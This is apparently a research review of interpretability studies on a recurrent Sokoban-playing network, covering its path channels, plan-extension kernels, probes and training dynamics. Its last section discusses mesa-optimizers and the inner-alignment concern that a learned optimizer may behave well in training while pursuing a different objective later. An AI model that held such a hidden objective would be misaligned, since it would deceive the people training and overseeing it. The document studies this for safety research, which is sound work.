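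The probe scores give a rough idea of the size of the difference. The observation-only baseline finds 35.7% of the pushes to the right and 19.4% of the agent's moves to the right. It seems to pick the same squares for both labels, so the agent's label would be RIGHT on about 1.8 times as many squares as the box label. In the second layer, the 1×1 probes find 91% of the pushes and 83% of the agent's moves. If the agent probe is as good on pushes as the box probe, it finds only about 73% of the walking moves to the right. This assumes that the two labels agree on every push square, which fails if the agent walks over the square first. A choice between equally short walks could also produce a gap of this size, so the gap does not prove that walking comes second.

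Two other networks that Bush and colleagues trained provide better evidence about the order. One has nine recurrent layers, which it runs once per step. Layers six to eight represent box pushes robustly, and layers eight and nine represent agent moves. The other is a ResNet, a feedforward network with 24 blocks. Its box probes improve until about the 10th block and its agent probes until about the 16th. Information in a ResNet travels only from earlier blocks to later ones, so its representation of the agent's path must finish forming after its representation of the box paths. But both kinds of probe improve over the first ten blocks, so the two computations appear to overlap.

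The results without NEVER vectors are harder to interpret. Leaving these vectors out reduced the edits' success much more on walks than on box routes. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign that the network plans the two in different ways, but the placement of the edits could also explain it. For a box, the researchers added the direction on the box's square, where the short and long routes both begin, so the new direction could compete directly with the old one. For a walk, they added it on the first square of the long path, which may have left the short path untouched. Adding the walking direction at a square that both paths share would help distinguish these explanations.

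Influence cannot run only from box paths to agent moves, because the agent edit on the Cutoff levels changed a box's route by adding only a future agent move. Taufeeque and colleagues have not shown how this feedback works in their network, and their evidence for the copying step is mainly the kernel from L1H17 to L1H18. Zeroing the kernels from the box channels to the agent channels would show how much of the agent's path the network can plan without the copy.

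## When the channels appear in training and in which networks

The individual channels described so far all belong to one fully trained network. Checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training, show how early its plan forms. Other networks show how much the plan depends on the random starting weights, the DRC design and the game.

### Probe scores in the first 50 million steps

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of their network's 250 million training steps. They trained new 1×1 probes on each checkpoint, because the labels depend on the agent's behaviour, which changes as it learns. The scores for both labels rose in all three layers, mostly early. At 50 million steps, the scores were still somewhat below those of the finished network.

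For each checkpoint, the researchers also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent failed when it acted immediately but solved after five thinking steps. This number was higher for checkpoints with higher probe scores. It was also higher for checkpoints whose decoded plan improved more between the first and 15th ticks of the pause. The second comparison is closer to the proposed mechanism because it concerns how the plan changes during the extra time.

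If the network's design alone made the labels decodable, the earliest checkpoints would already score well. Their scores are low, but this may be because an agent that has barely started training presumably moves almost at random, and no probe can predict random moves. Scores would then rise as the agent's behaviour became more regular, even if its memory contained no plan. Training separate probes on the observation alone for each checkpoint would show how much of the rise comes from more regular behaviour.

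The timing also cannot show that the plan causes the gain from thinking steps. A network improves at many things early in training, so almost any two measures of its skill will rise together. An agent that can't solve medium levels at all has nothing to gain from thinking steps, and the count leaves out levels that the agent solved without them but failed with them. The timing could have ruled out a plan in this form as the cause if the agent had gained from thinking steps before the labels became decodable.

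### The weights between box channels

Taufeeque and colleagues followed the weights of their own network through its 2 billion training steps. They examined the kernels that connect the short-term box-movement channels, which in the finished network let one direction suppress the others at a square. Let $s$ be the average weight from a direction's channels to channels for the same direction, and $c$ the average weight between different directions. Their measure is the normalized difference:

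$$D = \frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

It equals +1 when each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, and −1 when the opposite is true. Here are its values for some invented weights, except that the last row is close to the finished network:

| Same direction ($s$) | Different directions ($c$) | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.02 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | −0.01 | 1 |
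| 0.5 | −0.2 | 1 |

For the first 10 million steps, the averages $s$ and $c$ stayed near zero and $D$ was about −1. Over the next 9 million, $s$ became positive and $c$ negative, and $D$ reached +1 at about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The pattern then stayed the same while the weights grew, until $s$ reached about 0.5 and $c$ about −0.2.

$D$ is exactly +1 or −1 whenever $s$ and $c$ have opposite signs, however small they are, so the jump looks larger than the change behind it. The switch at 19 million steps marks when the signs became right, not when the weights became strong enough to choose between two routes. The early value of −1 may not mean much either, since two tiny averages with random signs would produce it a quarter of the time.

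Taufeeque and colleagues write that the plan-extension kernels and the winner-takes-all kernels emerge in separate phases. But their reported averages cannot separate the two, because a kernel from box-down to box-down contains both the weights that extend a path and those that reinforce a mark on its own square. They also appear to have chosen the channels by their role in the finished network. The weights do not show whether those channels already held routes at 19 million steps. The early rise in the other network's probe scores makes it plausible that they did, and calculating each channel's AUC at every checkpoint would test this.

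### An automatic search in five networks

Labelling 96 channels by eye is slow, so Taufeeque and colleagues automated it and applied the procedure to four more DRC(3,3) networks with different random starting weights. For each channel, the procedure tries different shifts and both signs, calculates how well the activations predict box or agent moves in each direction, and assigns a label if the AUC exceeds 0.95.

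A short-term channel must reach this threshold for moves in the next 10 steps and predict the next step better than the 50th. A long-term channel must reach the threshold for moves 10 to 50 steps ahead and predict the 50th step better than the next. For the grid next-action (GNA) channels, the procedure uses the second tick and only the immediate move. For the pooled next-action (PNA) channels, it first averages the activations over the board.

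These are the counts:

| Network | Box | Agent | Short-term | Long-term | GNA | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network ("Manual") | 31 | 7 | 33 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 26 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 31 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 28 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 26.8 | 7.2 | 29.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The paper marks the first row "Manual", its term for labelling by hand, but the row appears to show the automatic results for the main network. It lists 31 box-movement, 7 agent-movement and 3 GNA channels, whereas labelling by hand gave 20, 10 and 4. According to the paper's text, the automatic procedure found three of the four GNA channels and all the PNA channels in the main network, which matches the row. The paper does not explain the mismatch between the row's label and its counts.

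The AUC threshold may explain most of the extra box channels. Suppose boxes will be pushed off eight squares of a 100-square board, with only two of the pushes going left, and a channel marks all eight squares equally strongly. A square with a left push ties with the six other marked squares and beats the 92 unmarked ones. Ties count as half, so the AUC for left pushes is (92 + 3) / 98, or about 97%. The channel passes as a box-left channel even though it carries no information about direction. The researchers would have put it in the combined-path group if they had labeled it by hand.

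The procedure could also miss agent-movement channels. Some of them mark only moves that don't push a box, so they would score poorly on a label that includes pushes.

Taufeeque and colleagues report an F1 of 73.7% for automatically identifying the box and agent channels in the main network. One table in their appendix includes the eight next-action channels among the agent channels, which brings the hand-labelled total to 38, the same number the automatic procedure identified. An overlap of 28 channels between the two sets would give the reported F1 (56/76), and would mean that the procedure missed ten hand-labelled channels and added ten others.

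In all five networks, the number of agent channels equals the combined number of GNA and PNA channels or exceeds it by one. The agent column may therefore consist almost entirely of next-action channels. If so, the other four networks provide little evidence for separate channels that hold the agent's longer path.

The evidence for box channels is better. Every network has many channels that predict box moves well and some long-term channels, though one network has only two of these. In each network, the kernels between box channels also show the forward and backward extension pattern on average. Running the procedure on an untrained network would show how many channels pass the threshold without training.

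The evidence for winner-takes-all is less uniform. The paper's text reports the pattern in "most networks", while a figure caption reports it in all of them. The text's criterion also allows weights between directions to be "negative or weaker" than those within a direction, so it includes weak positive weights, which would not suppress anything.

These comparisons cover the labels and the average kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report edits, erasures or examples of retreat from dead ends for the other four networks. All five networks share a design and a game, so their agreement mainly shows that the box channels and their extension kernels do not depend on one particular set of starting weights.

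### One layer, nine layers and no recurrence

Bush and colleagues trained two other DRC networks that, like the main network, make nine layer updates before each move. DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. The main network, trained for 250 million steps, solved 97.3%.

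In DRC(1,9), the 1×1 probes did far better than the observation-only baseline for both labels, and the 3×3 probes were only slightly better than the 1×1 probes. A cell state with only 32 channels can therefore hold a decodable map of both pushes and agent moves, so the 59 path channels of the hand-inspected network are probably more than are needed to represent a plan. Vectors from the probes steered the agent very successfully in the Agent-Shortcut levels and less successfully in the Box-Shortcut levels, where they still did much better than random vectors.

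The plan a probe decodes from an agent can predict its behaviour better after extra thinking steps without the agent solving many more levels. In DRC(1,9), the decoded plan became more accurate over the 45 ticks of five thinking steps, but those steps raised success on medium levels by only 0.8%, or about eight levels in 1,000, which could easily be chance. DRC(9,1) gained 5.3% from the same number of steps.

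DRC(9,1) takes more moves to settle on a plan than the other two because it has only one tick per step. Edits to its box plan worked much better in the sixth layer than in the eighth, although the probes were somewhat more accurate in the eighth. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the box plan but only the sixth changes it.

Their 24-block ResNet carries no state from one move to the next, so it has to compute any plan from scratch each time. The researchers drew its box plan over the first ten blocks at the start of four episodes, and in only two of them was a successful plan in place by the tenth block. In one of those two, the arrows first led both left-hand boxes to the same target, then redirected one. The same correction occurs over ticks in DRC(3,3), so a plan can develop over successive blocks as well as over time.

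Edits to the ResNet were very successful in the first block, even though its probes were more accurate in later blocks. An edit in the first block leaves 23 blocks in which the rest of the plan can adjust, and this may matter more than probe accuracy. The researchers had to multiply the vectors by four for both the ResNet and DRC(9,1).

None of these experiments identified single path channels, and the probes would succeed equally well if the network spread each direction over many channels.

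### Memory from earlier moves in place of depth

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, separated the effect of memory between moves from that of depth within a move. They trained Sokoban agents made of ConvLSTM layers that run only once per step. Some kept their state from one move to the next, and others started afresh each time. The researchers varied the number of layers but adjusted the layers' width so that each step needed about the same amount of computation. These are the shares of unfiltered test levels solved at their largest computing budget, after 50 million training steps:

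| Layers | With memory (%) | Without memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 98.7 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| 16 | 88.6 | 93.0 |

A one-layer agent without memory gets only one layer update per move, so its failure is unsurprising. With memory, a one-layer agent can continue the computation on the next move. The deepest agents with memory may have done poorly because they were hard to train, a possibility the researchers could not rule out.

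They also trained 3×3 probes for agent moves on agents with memory, and compared how many moves the probes recovered at about 93% precision. At the start of an episode, the probes recovered more of the plan from the four-layer agent than from the two-layer one. The two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, and the two agents solved almost the same share of levels. A one-layer agent narrowed the gap with an eight-layer one but did not close it. These comparisons used only the 906 levels that all four agents solved, so they exclude levels that an agent might have failed because it planned too late.

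Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, instead used a network that applies one transformer block to the board up to 16 times within each move and keeps no memory between moves. They trained probes to predict upcoming box pushes in a shortest solution, choosing among 16 combinations of box and direction. Accuracy for the next push rose from 50% after one pass to 75% after 16 passes, but accuracy for the 16th push rose only from 27% to 30%.

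A decodable plan in Sokoban therefore requires neither a DRC nor convolutional memory. But these probes are much more powerful than the linear ones because they read the whole internal state and use attention, so they can compute part of the plan themselves. A probe on the input alone reached only 27% for the next push, which shows that the loops contribute a good deal. The result concerns optimal solutions rather than the agent's own moves, and it does not show that the transformer stores arrows on squares.

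### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues made one preliminary attempt at another game, training a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps on Mini PacMan. In this game, the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. Four pills in each maze let it eat the ghosts for a short time.

Probes found little evidence of the direction from which the agent would approach a square over the rest of the episode. After some experimentation, the researchers limited the label to the next 16 steps. Probes on single positions then predicted well whether the agent would visit a square, but did not predict the direction well. Probes that also used the eight neighbouring positions predicted the direction considerably better.

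The researchers offer two explanations. The network may mark only which squares the agent will visit, or it may spread the direction over neighbouring positions. The gain from the larger probe is consistent with both, because even if the marks had no direction, a 3×3 probe could predict some of the directions from which neighbouring squares lie on the path.

This difference from Sokoban makes sense because ghosts move, so a route for the whole episode would soon be out of date, and because the agent often crosses the same squares again. In the decoded examples, the agent seems to plan towards a nearby target, such as a pill or an edible ghost, and it often changes large parts of the plan. If so, a fixed limit of 16 steps would only roughly approximate what the network represents. The researchers chose the limit after other labels had failed and did not test the plan by editing it, so the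 evidence is much weaker than in Sokoban.

### Behaviour that the channels do not explain

Taufeeque and colleagues have interpreted the channels by hand in only one of these networks. Even in that network, they cannot explain when the agent switches between boxes or why small changes to a level sometimes change the agent's plan.

The agent leaves a half-pushed box only if, at its square, a mark for walking away beats the mark for the next push. If the agent's paths compete as box paths do, the path to the nearest box should usually win because it connects first. That would fit an agent that pushes the near box too early on a Cutoff level, but not one that leaves the box right in front of it.

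The researchers do not report how often small changes to a level alter the plan. If these changes alter it because nearly equal routes compete, the plan should change mostly on levels where two directions had almost equal marks on a box's square beforehand. The researchers could test this. If the plan also changes on levels where one direction had a much stronger mark, something else must be influencing the choice, perhaps in the 21 unlabelled channels.

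## Whether the channels form a world model, a value function or a goal

The kernels perform several functions that an ordinary planning program also needs. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network has counterparts of a transition model, which gives the result of each move, and a value function, which scores plans. They also called it a mesa-optimizer, roughly a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal search.

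The researchers compared the network's mechanisms to the components of classical planning only late in the project. In the acknowledgements, they thank a colleague, Chris Cundy, for insisting on a short takeaway, without which they "would not have realized" that the two match. They were therefore fitting familiar terms to mechanisms they had already found, which is a looser exercise than testing a prediction. The title of the first version included "transition model and value function". The revised version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, drops the phrase from its title but still makes the comparison.

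### Planning and search

Reinforcement learning researchers usually reserve the word "planning" for agents with an explicit model of their environment. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns a model of a game and runs a search on it. A network without such a model could never meet this definition, so Bush and colleagues dropped the requirement for a separate model and kept the requirement to predict consequences. On their definition, an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

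- It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates the plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

The evidence for the third condition is good, because edits to the decoded plan change the agent's route. The first condition is mostly met. The memory holds a map of moves rather than a sequence. Following the map gives the order of one box's pushes, but not always the order in which the agent moves the boxes.

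The second condition has the weakest support. Bush and colleagues call their evidence of evaluation "suggestive", and it consists mainly of examples in which a workable route replaced an unworkable one. A network could make these corrections with local rules that delete arrows near walls, but such rules would not easily explain the network's success on the corridor levels.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition of search, which requires an algorithm to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They had found no sign that it assigns a value to each plan. The number of thinking steps it needed for a level was also only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm that always examines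 the most promising position next.

The comparison with A* is weak evidence against search in general, because the network extends many paths at once. The time it needs should therefore depend more on the length of the longest path than on the number of alternative paths.

The 2025 results also weaken the earlier conclusion. On the level with two equally good routes, both routes were active at once, and the kernels between the two directions selected one. The 2024 definition allows rough methods of evaluation, and its key requirement is that the network represents competing plans and chooses between them. The network does this for the routes of a single box, but researchers have not shown that it compares whole solutions, such as two different orders for moving the boxes.

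A sceptic can accurately describe each mechanism as a learned rule of thumb, such as extending a marked path, cancelling it at a wall or weakening competing paths. But any search program also consists of simple rules. The disagreement is about whether these rules together compare alternatives by their consequences. Success on larger boards does not settle this, because local rules that apply at every square would also work there.

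An appendix to the later version lists four components that every search algorithm needs. They fit the network unevenly:

| Component | In A* | Closest equivalent in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | the whole board after each sequence of moves | marks on single squares |
| Transition model | the board that results from each legal move | kernels that extend paths |
| Rule for what to explore next | distance so far plus estimated distance left | no explicit choice, since all paths can grow at once |
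| Value function for choosing a plan | total length of the plan | strength of the marks |

### A model of pushes, not of the board

A transition model $T$ takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns the next state:

$$s' = T(s, a)$$

A Sokoban state includes the positions of the agent and all the boxes, but the extension kernels take only the marks on nearby squares as input. Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model because they encode where a push leads and steer paths towards legal moves. They also acknowledge that the network has no unified representation of the state and treats each box separately.

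This matters when one push changes what is possible for another. Suppose box A stands in a passage that box B must go through later. A program with a full transition model would compute the board after A has moved and find the passage clear. The signals that stop paths in the network come from the current board, where A is still in the way, so the network would need another mechanism to extend B's path through A's square before A moves.

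The extension kernels don't check whether the agent can get behind a box, so they can propose pushes that a true transition model would rule out immediately.

But the boxes are not completely independent. On the longest corridor levels, a path from the far box changed the planned push of the near one. The two paths met at a square, so the network could resolve the conflict without representing the board as it would be after the first push. Interactions at shared squares may replace much of the board simulation that an ordinary planner uses, at least when the conflict is about a particular square.

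The probe scores provide little evidence on this question. A world model should predict what would happen after any action, including ones the agent will not take, but the probes' labels record only what the agent went on to do. The route edits by Bush and colleagues are better evidence, because the network computed the rest of a long route from a single arrow. It could therefore compute where a box or the agent would go after a move it would not otherwise have chosen.

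"World model" is too broad a term for these mechanisms. The network models how a box moves from square to square, but researchers have not found a model of how the whole board changes.

### Two candidates for a value function

The network has an official value function, known as the critic, which is the output that estimates future reward. With $r_t$ for the reward $t$ steps from now, the critic estimates the average of:

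$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$$

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network with a discount $\gamma$ of 0.97, so later rewards count for less. The critic helps train the network but does not choose its moves.

In 2024, the researchers trained linear probes to reproduce the critic's output. Probes on a layer's whole state explained 97.7% to 99.7% of its variance, depending on the layer. Probes that received only each channel's average over the board explained almost as much, 95.2% to 99.5%. These averages contain no information about location, so the researchers suspect that the probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. More squares mean a longer solution and a lower value. Probes on single squares explained only 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers saw no sign that the output of these probes represented separate values for different plans.

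A second candidate, proposed in 2025, is the strength of the marks in the path channels. The marks carry positive signals from targets and negative signals from dead ends along a path, and they help the agent choose between branches, as a value function does in an ordinary planner.

The researchers' view has changed since 2024 partly because they now count something different as a value. The 2024 probes tested for the critic's estimate of reward, while the 2025 paper examines what determines which path the agent takes. The later account does not require a single number for each plan. Marks on different squares of one path can differ in strength, and each layer has its own version of the plan and of these strengths.

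According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the marks also do not capture the length of a plan at all, although training deducts 0.1 points for every step. Discounting favors shorter plans even more strongly. A final bonus of 10 is worth about 4.0 if it is 30 steps away and about 3.0 if it is 40 steps away, while the discounted penalties for the ten extra steps add up to only about 0.35. A value function that matched the training objective would therefore depend considerably on plan length.

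The strength of a mark could also be the network's estimate of whether a move is feasible, rather than how much it is worth. The two are hard to tell apart in Sokoban because every target is worth the same, so for a single box, almost any route that reaches a free target is good and any route that doesn't is bad. Researchers could separate them by training a network on a version where some targets are worth more than others. If the marks encode value, paths to the more valuable targets should have stronger marks even when all the targets are equally easy to reach.

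### The longer route that won

If the marks don't depend on a route's length, something else must explain why the network usually chooses the shortest route. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it keeps the first route to connect, which is normally the shortest. If both ends of a path grow by one square per update, a route of 7 squares needs about four updates and a route of 13 about seven.

The researchers wrote two partial routes into the network's starting hidden state, which removed the short route's usual head start. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network kept the 13-square route, whose marks arrived stronger. When the long route had one more square left to grow than the short one, the network kept the 7-square route. The researchers concluded that the network values finding a valid plan quickly over finding a short one.

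The result is good evidence that total length does not determine the choice, since a planner that compared lengths would have kept the route of 7 squares both times. It is weaker evidence that length has no effect, because the stronger marks could have outweighed a small penalty for length. Repeating the test on many levels, with the last stretch of the two routes matched for turns, would show whether length has any effect.

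Some of the step penalty may instead be built into the weights. The kernels for straight extension are stronger than those for turns. To turn a push by a right angle, the agent has to walk around the box, which takes at least two moves. A preference for straight routes therefore saves steps, even though nothing in the network's memory adds them up.

This account predicts that the network will sometimes choose badly without any editing. On a level with a short, winding route and a slightly longer, straighter one, the network might choose the longer route because it connects first or with stronger marks. The levels where Bush and colleagues removed a wall give this mixed support. Two plans kept the longer route, which suggests that a connected route can persist whatever its length, but three switched, which shows that a finished route can still be replaced.

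### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, such as the training process. The concern is that its objective may differ from the training objective, so that it behaves well in training and pursues something else later. Preventing this is the problem of inner alignment.

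Taufeeque and colleagues say their network proves that agents of this kind exist. They dismiss an earlier candidate, transformers that internally fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, as hardly agentic. Their own network acts in an environment over many steps, and they can identify its planning process and what they regard as its learned value function. That function lacks the training reward's penalty for each step, a difference they call benign. In their 2026 conference talk, they again called the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but said only that they could identify "sort of a value function".

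Their case for the search half of the definition is reasonable. The network keeps several partial routes for a box, drops those that fail and selects among the rest, though nobody programmed it to do this.

Whether the network explicitly represents an objective is more doubtful. It marks where the targets are, and its kernels start paths there, so the rule that boxes go to targets shapes every plan. But this rule may be built into the planning procedure rather than represented as a separate objective that the procedure uses. In A*, a programmer can replace the test for a finished puzzle and leave the rest of the search unchanged. Researchers have not found a part of this network that they could similarly replace to make it plan for something else, such as moving boxes away from targets.

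The answer depends heavily on the definition, as a simpler network from the same line of research shows. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that was trained on 9×9 mazes with the correct path marked and then run on a 33×33 maze. The post describes the network as "technically a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two points in a maze, but not very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers, because it can pursue so few goals. Those mazes have only one path between any two points, so the network never has to choose between valid solutions. The Sokoban network does, which makes it a better example. Its range of goals is still very narrow, since moving the targets changes where the boxes should go but not what counts as success.

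The missing step cost is also a mild example of the mismatch that worries alignment researchers. "Keep the first route that connects" usually produces the same route as "keep the shortest route", but the two rules produced different routes when researchers altered the starting state. Whether this is a different goal or only a shortcut in pursuing the same one depends on whether the marks count as values. The agent's habit of pushing a near box too early is not good evidence of a different goal, because extra thinking time often corrects it, which suggests that the agent acted before its plan was ready.

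In the talk, the researchers aimed to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and to find out its true goal. Their work does more for the first aim than the second. They knew from the start that the network had been trained to put boxes on targets, and this told them what to look for in the channels. A harder test would be to train several networks on different rewards and ask another team, without telling them the rewards, to identify each network's reward from its channels and kernels alone.
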